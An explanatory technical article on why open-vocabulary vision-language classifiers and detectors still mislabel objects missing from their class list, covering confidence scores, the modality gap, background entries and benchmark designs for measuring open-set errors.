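# Why open-vocabulary vision-language classifiers are not open-set: unlisted objects, false labels and how to measure them

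## How an open-vocabulary model picks a label, and what counts as unknown

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as horse, cow or car. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels the box with a class name. Traditionally, engineers fixed the classes before training, and adding a class required new labelled pictures and another round of training. Open-vocabulary vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text and accept whatever class names the user types in, without retraining.

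Users can change an open-vocabulary model's list of names, but the list is always finite, and unlisted objects still turn up. A recognition system is open-set if it can reject such objects as unknown instead of giving them one of the listed names. Published papers disagree on whether open-vocabulary models are open-set. Much of the disagreement is about what "open-set" means, and resolving it requires first looking at how these models choose a label.

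### From picture to name

Much of this work builds on CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, of fixed length. A text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Because the lengths match, one can treat the embeddings as positions in a shared space and measure how close a picture is to a phrase.

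The team collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the training program compared every picture with every text, over a billion combinations, and adjusted both encoders to make true pairs more similar and false pairs less similar. Training uses no list of classes; someone supplies the classes later, when they want to use the model.

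Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, whose study was by their own account the first to measure systematically how these models handle unlisted objects, set out the notation. The user supplies a query set $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_N\}$ of $N$ class names. Software puts each name into a short prompt, such as "a photo of a horse", and the text encoder turns prompt number $i$ into an embedding $e^q_i$. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $e^I$. Then:

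$$s_i = \frac{e^I \cdot e^q_i}{\lVert e^I \rVert \, \lVert e^q_i \rVert}, \qquad \hat{y} = q_k \quad \text{with} \quad k = \arg\max_i s_i$$

The first formula is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The $N$ values together form the similarity vector $s^q$. The argmax is the position of the largest value, and the name at that position becomes the label. Most implementations write several prompts for each name, but the rule is essentially the same. Two 2026 papers on quite different problems, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* and *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning*, still give the rule in this form.

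A detector repeats these steps for each region of the picture that might hold an object, with $e^I$ now standing for the embedding of that region. Some detectors combine words and picture earlier than CLIP does. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector in which image and text features influence one another at three stages, before each of 900 candidate objects is compared with the text by dot product. (The paper calls these candidates "queries", but they are not the class names.) In such detectors, the embedding of a region depends partly on the list, but the scores still refer only to words the user supplied.

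Suppose a model can recognise zebras, in the sense that a photograph of a zebra lies closer to "a photo of a zebra" than to the prompts for other animals. Its user lists only three names, horse, cow and car, and then a zebra walks past the camera. If the similarities are 0.26 for horse, 0.21 for cow and 0.15 for car (the figures are invented), the label is "horse". If the list had also included "zebra", with a similarity of 0.31, the label would have been "zebra". The encoders retain what they learned about zebras, but the model compares the image only with the prompts for the listed names, so it cannot output "zebra". It also cannot output "none of these" unless somebody builds in that option, for instance with a minimum score or the extra "background" entry that most detectors have.

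### What is finite: the training classes or the list

The open-set problem is older than open-vocabulary models. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) distinguished classification, which means telling apart a given set of classes, from recognition, where a few classes of interest sit in a much larger space of other things. A biologist may care about a single species of fish, for example, but the camera will also record everything else that swims by. Scheirer and colleagues argued that a classifier for such problems must be able to reject an input as well as return the most likely class.

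Their formal definition sorts classes by what happened in training. There is a class of interest, $P$, with positive training examples. There are other known classes, $K$, which supply negative examples. And there is a larger universe $U$ of classes that appear only in testing. Test images come from all three, and the task is to find a recognition function $f$ that accepts members of $P$ and nothing else. Since nobody has examples from $U$, ordinary training error cannot measure the danger they pose, so Scheirer and colleagues added a term that they called open space risk:

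$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $O$ is open space, the region far from any known example, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the positive training examples. With $f(x) = 1$ for "accept" and 0 otherwise, the ratio is the share of accepted space where there is no evidence for accepting anything. The best $f$ minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. The paper's example is a dog classifier with a straight boundary between dogs and a group of frogs and birds. A raccoon, which was not in the training data, falls on the dog side because nothing limits how far the dog region extends.

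They also proposed a measure of how open a given problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

Suppose a conventional classifier is trained to recognize horses, cows and cars, then tested on those three classes plus zebras. The openness of this problem is about 7 percent. If the test had 100 classes in total, the openness would be 76 percent.

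The field kept this view for a decade. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) extended the problem to deep networks, which always have a most likely class whatever the input. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) still attributed the difficulty to incomplete knowledge of the world at training time.

Defining unknown classes as those absent from training does not work for a model like CLIP. Radford and colleagues collected its training images by searching with 500,000 terms, starting from every word that occurs at least a hundred times in the English Wikipedia, so the images very likely include zebras. If zebras count as a training class in the example above, the openness formula gives minus 7 percent, which is outside its intended range. The 2013 definition applies only when openness is greater than zero, so read literally, it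 does not cover the zebra, even though the model still labels it a horse.

Miller and colleagues redefined the closed-set assumption in terms of the query set $Q$ instead of the training classes. The assumption is that every class the model encounters in use is in $Q$, and the situation is open-set whenever the assumption fails. An unknown object is any object whose class is not in $Q$, whether or not training included thousands of pictures of it. The model makes an open-set error if it gives such an object one of the listed names. Labelling a cow "horse" when both names are on the list is a closed-set error.

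### New names, unlisted objects, strange pictures

An open-vocabulary classifier should label zebras correctly once "zebra" is added to its list, whereas an open-set classifier should leave a zebra unlabelled while its list holds only horse, cow and car. The survey *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines both tasks in terms of base and novel classes. The base classes, $C_B$, have labels in training, and the novel classes, $C_N$, do not. The right answer for each object lies in $C_B \cup C_N$ in an open-vocabulary evaluation and in $C_B \cup \{u\}$ in an open-set evaluation, where $u$ is a single label meaning "unknown". Because the open-vocabulary evaluation has no $u$, a model could get a perfect score on it without being able to reject anything.

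Unfamiliar image conditions, known as covariate shift, are a separate problem from unlisted objects. A picture of a horse in fog may look unlike the training images even though "horse" is on the list. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) reports tests of three detectors, including Grounding DINO, on image collections of this kind and under fifteen types of image corruption. For each image, the experimenters supplied the list of object categories present in it. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the conditions, but the results don't show how the detectors handle unlisted objects. A detector could do well on all the corrupted images and still label every zebra a horse if "zebra" were not on the list. The literature uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both cases, so a paper that reports good OOD performance may have tested either.

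### Why some writers call these models open-set

The looser usage dates from the beginning, when Radford and colleagues wrote of learning "an open set of visual concepts" from language. Liu and colleagues used "open-set object detection" in their paper's subtitle and explained in a footnote that they treat "open-set", "open-world" and "open-vocabulary" detection as one task, finding arbitrary objects that a person specifies in words. Others have followed them. For example, *A Holistically Point-guided Text Framework for Weakly-Supervised Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) calls Grounding DINO an open-set detector on the grounds that its pre-training extends it beyond fixed categories.

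In a survey, Wu and colleagues write that many open-vocabulary methods effectively eliminate the distinction between closed-set and open-set scenarios, because the model has already learned to align images with a vast vocabulary and users can extend it to a new domain without collecting data. Miller and colleagues cite the survey for the view they set out to refute, that such models are open-set by default. But the survey includes the "unknown" label in its definition of open-set learning, and the passage is about how easily users can extend a detector. It is right about that, because for common objects, being missing from the training classes mostly no longer rules out a correct name.

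But this doesn't mean the model can handle objects nobody named. Miller and colleagues' central point follows directly from the plain argmax rule. The output is always a member of $Q$, so an object outside $Q$ always gets a wrong label. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the scores reveal these errors and whether a background entry catches them. The errors matter even when users list everything they care about, because someone who lists only horses will find zebras among the horses. *QueryAdapter* (2025), which presents a method for adapting these models to a user's request, states that training on open-vocabulary concepts makes the models robust to open-set conditions, but that defining a query set brings back the closed-set assumption.

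### When the name is on the list and the model still cannot use it

A definition based only on the list also misses some cases. Suppose the user adds the name of a gadget released after the model's training ended. The name is now in $Q$, so by Miller and colleagues' definition the gadget is not an unknown object, and a wrong label for it is a closed-set error. Yet the text encoder may not be able to give the name a useful embedding.

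Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, take up this side of the problem with a benchmark called OODConceptBench. They argue that for a pretrained model, membership of a predefined label set no longer fully describes what the model can recognise: a concept absent from the list may be perfectly familiar. So they put the boundary in the model. For an image $x$, the concept $a$ that the benchmark assigns to it, and a model $m$, let $s_m(x, a)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for the concept. Then

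$$R_m(x, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_m(x, a) > \tau_m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_m$ is a threshold that they calibrate for each model separately on a common pool of 2,000 reference images. A value of 1 counts as recognition. A value of 0 puts the pair on the OOD side of that model's boundary, and the same pair may fall on different sides for different models.

This definition covers the new gadget, which the list-based one misses, but it is narrower than the word "recognise" suggests. The formula compares the image with one prompt and a threshold, not with other names, so a zebra photograph could pass the threshold for "zebra" even if "horse" scored higher. It also does not test whether a model without "zebra" on its list would avoid labelling the photograph "horse". Luo and colleagues caution that other prompts or another calibration may change individual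 measurements.

The competing definitions therefore give different verdicts on the same photograph, and each verdict is correct for the question behind it.

| Definition | Is the zebra unknown if the list is horse, cow, car? | Practical question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheirer and colleagues: the class was absent from training | No, if training included zebras | Will the classifier meet things that its training data never covered? |
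| Liu and colleagues: "open-set" means detecting whatever the user names | The question does not arise; the user can add "zebra" | Can I add a class without training again? |
| Miller and colleagues: the class is not in the query set | Yes | With this list in place, what happens when something else appears? |
| Luo and colleagues: similarity to the concept's own prompt fails the model's threshold | No, if the zebra prompt passes | If I put this name on the list, can this model match it to a picture? |

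Someone setting up a camera has reason to ask the last of these questions while choosing the names for the list, and to ask Miller and colleagues' question once the list is fixed.

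## Why an object missing from the list gets a listed label

The argmax rule picks the label whose text is most similar to the image, however small that similarity is. If the list contains only horse, cow and car, the classifier will therefore give one of those three labels even to an image of a blank wall or a screen of static.

To reject the zebra, the system therefore needs a second rule. Usually, it computes a confidence score $\psi$ for each prediction, accepts the label if $\psi$ is at least a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise reports the object as unknown. This works to the extent that zebras labelled "horse" score lower than horses labelled "horse". None of the common choices for $\psi$ (a softmax value, the raw cosine similarity or a sigmoid value) guarantees this.

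### Softmax measures the lead over the other names

CLIP's similarities lie close together, so software multiplies them by a scale factor before turning them into percentages. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the factor as 100. The softmax function then converts the scaled similarities $100\,s_i$ into positive values that add up to one:

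$$p_i = \frac{e^{100 s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{100 s_j}}$$

The confidence score is the largest of these values. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{100 s_k}$, where $k$ is the position of the winning name, gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-100 (s_k - s_j)}}$$

Only the differences $s_k - s_j$ are left, so the score depends on how far the winner leads each of the other names. Even a small lead can produce a high score. With two names on the list, a lead of 0.01 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, 0.03 gives 20 to 1, and 0.05 gives almost 150 to 1.

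Take the zebra again, with new invented similarities.

| Photograph and list | Cosine similarities | Softmax values |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra; horse, cow, car | 0.27, 0.24, 0.18 | 95.2%, 4.7%, 0.01% |
| Horse; horse, cow, car | 0.30, 0.27, 0.21 | 95.2%, 4.7%, 0.01% |
| Zebra; horse, cow, car, zebra | 0.27, 0.24, 0.18, 0.31 | 1.8%, 0.1%, under 0.01%, 98.1% |

The photograph of the real horse scores 0.03 higher than the zebra photograph in similarity to every prompt. But adding 0.03 to all the similarities multiplies every term in the softmax formula by $e^3$, and the factor cancels. Both photographs get "horse" at 95%, so no threshold on that percentage can separate them. Another common score, the entropy of the softmax values, measures how evenly the total is spread over the names. It can't separate the photographs either, because it is computed from the same percentages.

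In the last row of the table, "zebra" is added to the list and gets 98%, while "horse" drops from 95% to less than 2%, although the similarity between the photograph and "horse" is still 0.27. So the 95% was at best an estimate of how likely the photograph was to show a horse, assuming that it showed a horse, a cow or a car. This is the closed-set assumption, and it is built into the softmax formula because the denominator sums over only the listed names.

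The score also changes with the length of the list. If the user deletes "cow", the classifier labels the zebra "horse" at 99.99%. If "horse" is the only name left, the softmax value is 100% for every picture, including the blank wall. Adding names lowers the value. If the winner leads every other name by 0.05, its softmax value is about 99% with three names and about 13% with 1,000, although the picture matches the winning name equally well in both cases. A threshold chosen for one list may be useless for another.

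In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured these leads on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For each image, they subtracted the highest similarity to any false name from the similarity to the true name. The results clustered around zero, with a median of 0.005. Even when the right name is on the list, it is often barely ahead or slightly behind, so an unlisted zebra does not have to resemble a horse very closely to give "horse" a lead just as large.

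The softmax value is still informative. The two photographs in the table have equal leads only because the example was built that way. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) reports that for CLIP-like models, the highest similarity tends to be further above the average when the object's class is on the list. According to the paper, softmax therefore helps to separate listed from unlisted classes in CLIP, whereas it can make the separation worse in conventionally trained classifiers. But this is only a tendency, and many photographs of zebras will still show a clear lead for "horse" when "zebra" is not on the list.

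### Why the raw cosine does not settle the matter

Miller and colleagues compared raw cosine similarity with softmax on the five classifiers for which they could compute both scores, and on all five the raw cosine was worse at telling true positives from open-set errors. A threshold on the cosine would have worked in the table, however, because the horse scored 0.30 and the zebra 0.27, so a cut at 0.28 accepts the horse and rejects the zebra.

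A fixed threshold of 0.28 doesn't make sense, because a score of 0.28 doesn't mean the same thing for every picture and every name. The scores are also compressed into a narrow range. For 15 CIFAR-100 classes, Ren and colleagues found an average similarity between images and prompts of 0.20 across all pairs and 0.26 for correct pairs. These averages correspond to angles of about 78 and 75 degrees.

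Part of the reason is the modality gap, the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of their shared space. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the competing explanations. One is that randomly initialised encoders already place image and text embeddings in narrow cones pointing in different directions, and training fails to bring the cones together. The review concludes that nobody can yet fully explain how the gap arises. Larger models have not removed it. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and finds that it mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but accuracy does not follow the same pattern.

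If the gap lowered every similarity by the same amount, it would be harmless, since the user could just lower the threshold. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, show why the amount varies. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction in the embedding space accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the two averages. Call this direction $v$. Each embedding has a coordinate along $v$, which one can write as the average for its kind plus a remainder: $\bar\beta_{\text{img}} + r_x$ for an image $x$ and $\bar\beta_{\text{txt}} + r_t$ for a prompt $t$. With embeddings of length one, the cosine similarity is then exactly

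$$s(x,t) = S_\perp + \underbrace{\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}}_{A} + \underbrace{\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\, r_t}_{B} + \underbrace{\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}\, r_x}_{C} + \underbrace{r_x r_t}_{D}$$

where $S_\perp$ is the similarity in all the other directions. $A$ is the same for every pair. $B$ depends only on the prompt, so it raises or lowers one name for all pictures alike. $C$ depends only on the image, so it raises or lowers all names for one picture. $D$ depends on both.

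In an invented example, the average coordinate is 0.5 for images and −0.4 for prompts, so $A$ is −0.20. A prompt whose coordinate is −0.36 instead of −0.40 scores 0.02 higher on every picture, whatever it shows. An image whose coordinate is 0.45 instead of 0.50 scores 0.02 higher with every name. Together, $B$ and $C$ alone add 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 that separated the horse from the zebra.

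The decomposition may also explain why softmax did better in Miller and colleagues' comparison. $C$ is the same for every name on the list, so it cancels in the softmax, as the added 0.03 did in the table. It does not cancel in the raw cosine, so it affects whether an image passes a threshold on that score. $B$ remains in both scores.

Sharma and Saxena's experiments indicate that $B$ is large enough to matter. They subtracted the average image coordinate along $v$ from each image, which removes $A$ and $B$ from the scores, and ran three encoders on five classification datasets. The labels changed for 27% of the images. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, as 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. The remaining changes were from one wrong label to another. So the per-name offset decides many labels, but it isn't pure noise. These tests measured accuracy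 on listed classes, but the equation holds for any image and any prompt, including an image of a zebra compared with "horse".

Other work finds the same kind of variation without analysing the geometry. *SPARC*, a 2025 method for assigning several labels to an image, starts from the finding that the scores have biases specific to the image and to the prompt, and that standardising the scores removes much of them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) compares full captions with prompts that name one or several objects, and finds that the scores vary with how specific the text is and do not strictly track whether it is correct. Replacing "horse" with "a brown horse standing in a field" may therefore change the score for reasons that have little to do with whether the image contains a horse.

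One response is to give each name its own threshold. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) proposes this for deciding whether a picture shows one given class, because a constant threshold assumes the same level for every class. In *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which uses CLIP to pick out relevant images for testing automated driving, the best thresholds in the four cases reported ranged from 0.740 to 0.779 in cosine distance, or roughly 0.22 to 0.26 in similarity. Separate thresholds correct for $B$ but not for $C$, which differs from picture to picture. They also require a way to estimate the right level for a name the user has just typed in.

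### Independent scores and the sigmoid

Softmax forces the names to share a fixed total. Some models avoid this by scoring each name separately with a sigmoid function, among them the classifier SigLIP and four of the seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested. In a simple form the score is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s_i + b)}}$$

where $a$ is a positive scale factor and $b$ an offset, both fixed once training is over. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to anything in particular.

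Let $a = 100$ and $b = -28$, which are again invented values. The zebra from the table then gets about 27% for "horse", 2% for "cow" and almost nothing for "car", a total of 29%. The real horse gets 88% for "horse" and 27% for "cow", a total of 115%. Adding "zebra" to the list gives the zebra 95% for that name and does not change its 27% for "horse". This improves on softmax in one respect, because all the listed names can now score low together. A threshold of 50% would reject the zebra when "zebra" is not on the list.

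The improvement is only as good as the cosine behind it, however. Because the sigmoid always rises with $s_i$, the condition $\sigma_i \geq \theta$ is the same as

$$s_i \geq \frac{1}{a}\left( \ln \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} - b \right)$$

With the numbers above, a threshold of 50% on the sigmoid is equivalent to a threshold of 0.28 on the cosine. The two rules accept and reject the same predictions, so shifts in the cosine from picture to picture and from name to name affect the sigmoid too. If another photograph of a zebra scores 0.03 higher for every name, the sigmoid score for "horse" rises to 88% and the label is accepted. Miller and colleagues report only the sigmoid score for such models because the results for the cosine would be identical.

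Scoring each label independently also only partly solves the problem. A sigmoid score for "horse" measures how well a picture matches the word "horse". Zebras look a lot like horses, so a fairly high score for a zebra is reasonable, and nothing in the formula lowers it when an unlisted word would fit better. If "horse" has the highest score and the system takes the argmax without a threshold, the label is "horse" whether the score is 88% or 8%.

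### The background option in detectors

Most detectors have a background entry because they have to score many regions that contain nothing of interest, such as patches of sky or half a fence. Six of the seven open-vocabulary detectors that Miller and colleagues tested had one. Five represented it by a vector of zeros. The sixth, ViLD, passed the word "background" through the text encoder like any other class name.

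The all-zero vector has a dot product of zero with everything, so it is chosen only if the similarity to every listed name is below zero. It therefore works as a fixed threshold at zero. With CLIP-like similarities, it would practically never be chosen. In the zebra example, where "horse" has a similarity of 0.27, the zero vector's softmax value would be about two in a trillion. The vector becomes useful when training has pushed the similarities for uninteresting regions down to zero or below, as a detector can learn to do for sky and fences.

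Zebras are harder because an open-vocabulary detector has to treat the same zebra in two ways. Background should score higher than "horse" while "zebra" is missing from the list, but lower than "zebra" once the user adds it. In the example, the similarity to background would have to be between 0.27 and 0.31. For a teapot, the best wrong name might score 0.17 and "teapot" 0.24, so background would have to score between those values. A constant score of zero is below both ranges, and no other constant falls in both.

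Similarity to the word "background" varies from region to region, but there is no reason for it to be highest when a region's object is missing from the list. A zebra has four legs and a mane, so its embedding is likely to be nearer to "horse" than to "background", a word people use for whatever is behind the animal.

A single vector, however well chosen, has a high cosine similarity only with embeddings that point in roughly its own direction, and unknown objects point in many directions. Suppose $m$ kinds of unknown object have embeddings at right angles to one another. The average of these embeddings is equally similar to each, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 for four kinds and 0.1 for a hundred. Real embeddings are less spread out, so the similarity would fall less, but for the same reason. The vector for "horse" doesn't have this problem because it only has to match things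 that look like horses.

Su, Huang and Chen (2026) write in *OOVDet* that open-vocabulary detectors often assign unlisted objects to similar listed categories with high confidence. Because the number of unknown categories is unlimited, their detector also groups them all into one class, but it learns the representation of this class from artificial examples instead of using zeros or a stock word. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the older detectors still made many open-set errors despite having a background entry.

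### Why no threshold removes the errors

All these scores are compared with a threshold, and how well a threshold separates true positives from open-set errors depends on how the scores of each group are distributed. Suppose a classifier with a long list produces 100 true positives and 100 open-set errors, with the invented scores below. Each block stands for five predictions.

| Confidence score | True positives | Open-set errors |
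|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | █████████ 45 | ███ 15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | █████ 25 | ███ 15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | ███ 15 | ████ 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | ██ 10 | █████ 25 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | █ 5 | █████ 25 |

The score is informative, since true positives cluster at high values and errors at low ones. But a threshold of 0.2, which keeps 95 of the true positives, also admits 75 of the errors, so only 56% of the accepted labels are correct. A threshold of 0.8 cuts the errors to 15 but rejects 55 true positives, and a quarter of the accepted labels are still wrong. The share of accepted labels that are correct is the open-set precision, and the share of true positives that are kept is the recall. As long as the scores of true positives and errors overlap, raising the threshold to increase precision lowers recall.

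Real scores overlap in this way too. When *CLIPping the Limits* sorted driving images by their distance to the prompt "snow", most of the snowy images were separate from the others, but the two groups mixed at intermediate distances, where no threshold could separate them. Snow is a condition of the whole scene, which arguably makes it an easier case than a zebra among horses.

Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function does not help, because the threshold moves with them and exactly the same predictions pass. Switching to a different score can help, because softmax and cosine rank pictures differently. But if a zebra and a horse have the same similarities to horse, cow and car, no score computed only from those similarities can separate them. That takes other information, such as the similarity to a word that is not on the list.

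Miller and colleagues plotted the softmax scores of true positives and open-set errors and found that the two overlap at opposite ends of the scale for image classifiers and detectors. The classifiers gave many open-set errors very high scores, so even a strict threshold lets some through, and a user who wants high precision has to give up most of the true positives. The detectors gave many correct detections low scores, so a user who wants to keep nearly all of them has to set the threshold very low, where most of the open-set errors are.

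## Building a test with objects missing from the list

To measure how much the scores of true positives and open-set errors overlap, an experimenter needs examples of both. A standard benchmark lists every class in its dataset, so it supplies true positives but no clean set of open-set errors. Miller and colleagues get both by running each picture through the model twice.

### Two passes over the same images

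Let $L$ be the full set of class names in a dataset and $Y$ the set of classes labelled in one image. In a classification dataset $Y$ holds one class, and in a detection dataset it often holds several. The procedure for each image is:

1. Run the model with the full list, $Q = L$. Keep the true positives with their confidence scores and discard all other predictions. For a detector, the box must fit as well as the name. The usual requirement is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5, meaning that the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.
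2. Run the model again with $\tilde{Q} = L \setminus Y$, the list without any class labelled in the image. No remaining name should be right, so every prediction is an open-set error. Keep all of them with their scores.

Neither pass applies a minimum score, because the choice of threshold comes afterwards.

This example uses an invented detector and a dataset with five classes: horse, zebra, cow, dog and car. The detector produces sigmoid scores, so the score for one class does not change when other classes are added to the list or removed from it.

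| Image | Pass one, all five names | Pass two, labelled classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| A zebra | "zebra" 0.92, kept | List: horse, cow, dog, car. "Horse" 0.71 |
| A cow | "horse" 0.55, discarded | List: horse, zebra, dog, car. "Horse" 0.55 |
| A horse, a dog and a car | "horse" 0.88 and "car" 0.80, kept; dog missed | List: zebra, cow. "Zebra" 0.64 on the horse, "cow" 0.22 on the dog |

This gives three true positives (0.92, 0.88 and 0.80) and four open-set errors (0.71, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.22). The cow gets the label "horse" in both passes, which counts as a closed-set error in the first and an open-set error in the second.

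For a classifier like CLIP, the second pass needs almost no computation. The similarity between an image and a name does not depend on the other names, so the experimenter can delete the true class from the stored similarities, pick the highest one left and recompute the softmax. A detector like Grounding DINO has to process the image again because the list affects its region embeddings.

Miller and colleagues applied the procedure to the validation sets of ImageNet-1k (50,000 images, 1,000 classes) and COCO (4,952 images, 36,781 labelled objects, 80 classes). The resulting error counts are not very informative without the scores. On ImageNet, any classifier that cannot reject an image makes exactly 50,000 open-set errors in the second pass. On COCO, the number depends on how many boxes a detector returns. Four of their seven detectors averaged exactly 100 or 300 errors per image, which looks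 like a limit on the number of boxes.

Because both passes use the same photographs, a difference in scores cannot come from the camera, the lighting or the style of the pictures. But the list changes from image to image, which would not happen in most deployed systems. The equal balance of known and unknown objects is also artificial. Every ImageNet picture is used once as known and once as unknown, whereas a wildlife camera might record ten unlisted animals for each listed one, or the reverse.

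### Why a detector's false positives are not enough

Detectors already make open-set errors in an ordinary one-pass test, because the pictures are full of things for which the dataset has no class. Counting those errors would be simpler than running a second pass, but they are mixed with other false positives. Suppose the invented detector finds a horse and a cow standing by a water trough, and also returns four wrong boxes:

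- "horse" around the horse's head only, which is the right name with a bad box;
- "horse" around the whole horse a second time, which is a duplicate;
- "horse" around the cow, which is a closed-set error;
- "car" around the trough, which is an open-set error.

Only the box on the trough is evidence about unlisted objects. For a side comparison, Miller and colleagues counted a box as a closed-set error if it had the wrong name and an IoU above 0.1 with a labelled object. This rule is reasonable but rough. If the detector labelled a blanket on the horse's back "car", the box could count as a closed-set error even though "blanket" was not on the list. In the second pass, the errors don't need to be sorted, provided that the labels are complete.

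### Three other designs

In a **fixed split**, the experimenter divides the classes once and uses the same list for every image. Su and colleagues built two such benchmarks for OOVDet. OOV-COCO has 20 classes that the detector is trained on, 20 that it is not trained on but that are on the list, and 40 that are not on the list. OOV-VOC divides the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, an older detection dataset, into groups of 10, 5 and 5.

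This is closer to how people use a detector, with one list, one threshold, and listed and unlisted objects in the same scene. It also suits methods that need training, since the experimenter can keep the unlisted classes out of the training labels. Because the unlisted objects have labelled boxes, the experimenter can also check whether the detector finds them and marks them as unknown. But the result depends on how the classes are split. A list with "horse" but not "zebra" makes a harder test than one that omits both, so testing several splits would give better evidence than testing one.

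Su and colleagues describe the unlisted classes as entirely unknown to the model. This is probably too strong, because the captions used to train the model's text encoder may well mention some of them.

**A separate dataset.** The known objects come from one dataset and the unknown ones from another that supposedly contains none of the listed classes. Every detection in the second dataset is then an error, so nobody needs to draw boxes there. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) examines a widely used benchmark of this kind. Its known classes come from Pascal VOC or BDD100k, a driving-scene dataset, and its unknown objects from parts of COCO and Open Images.

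They found that the benchmark cannot penalise a detector for failing to detect an object. One detector trained on the driving scenes returned nothing above its threshold for 59% of the Open Images pictures, so its published scores described only the other 41%. A more basic problem is that the two datasets may differ in style as well as content. If all the known objects are in dashcam footage and all the unknown ones are in holiday photographs, a score can separate them by image style alone.

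**Queries for absent categories.** In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) ran a small pilot on 100 COCO images with OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector. They queried the detector only for classes absent from an image's annotations, in several wordings, and counted a false alarm if it returned at least one box scoring 0.10 or more. This is like the second pass with one name at a time. It shows which names and wordings set off false alarms, but not which name would score highest if the detector had several to choose from for the same object. The test also requires independent scores or a background option, because a plain softmax over a single name is always 100%.

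| Design | Same list for every image | Known and unknown objects from the same pictures | Names compete | Can reveal ignored unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed split | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Separate dataset | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the unknown objects have boxes |
| Absent categories | No | Yes | No | No |

Two passes are the best starting point for a model that needs no further training, because they turn any well-labelled dataset into a test. Someone who already knows which list they will use should add a fixed-list test on pictures from where the system will run.

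### How close the unknown objects are

Removing one class from a long list usually leaves the classes most similar to it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that more than a tenth of ImageNet-1k consists of dog breeds. When the second pass removes "Siberian husky", the classifier can still choose from over a hundred other breeds. A two-pass result on ImageNet therefore largely reflects confusion between similar classes, and a poor result does not mean that the model would label a teapot as a husky.

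Montoya and colleagues made distance part of the test. They sorted 7,767 images into three grades:

| Grade | Known classes | Images from COCO | Images from Open Images | Examples of unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Pascal VOC | 1,174 | 908 | zebra (near horse), laptop (near television), fox (near dog) |
| Far | Pascal VOC | 938 | 1,179 | classes with no close VOC relative |
| Farther | BDD100k | 1,873 | 1,695 | everyday objects, for a detector trained on driving scenes |

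The tests used conventional detectors with fixed classes, not vision-language models, but an experimenter could give an open-vocabulary detector the 20 VOC names and run it on the same images. Near objects were the most likely to get a listed name, and also the most likely to be found and marked as unknown (about 14%). In the farther grade, the share found and marked as unknown was about 3% for methods that use the detector's output scores and about 9% for methods that use its internal features. The detectors ignored most unknown objects in all three grades. Whether distant objects are "easier" therefore depends on the application. They get fewer false labels, which is good for counting animals, but avoiding a false label doesn't make a car safer if it fails to detect the obstacle.

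The far and farther grades are hard to compare because the known dataset changes too. The standard Faster R-CNN detector had a mean average precision (the usual accuracy measure for detectors) of 48.7 on VOC but only 31.2 on BDD100k. Some of the drop in the farther grade may come from a weaker detector or a different style of picture.

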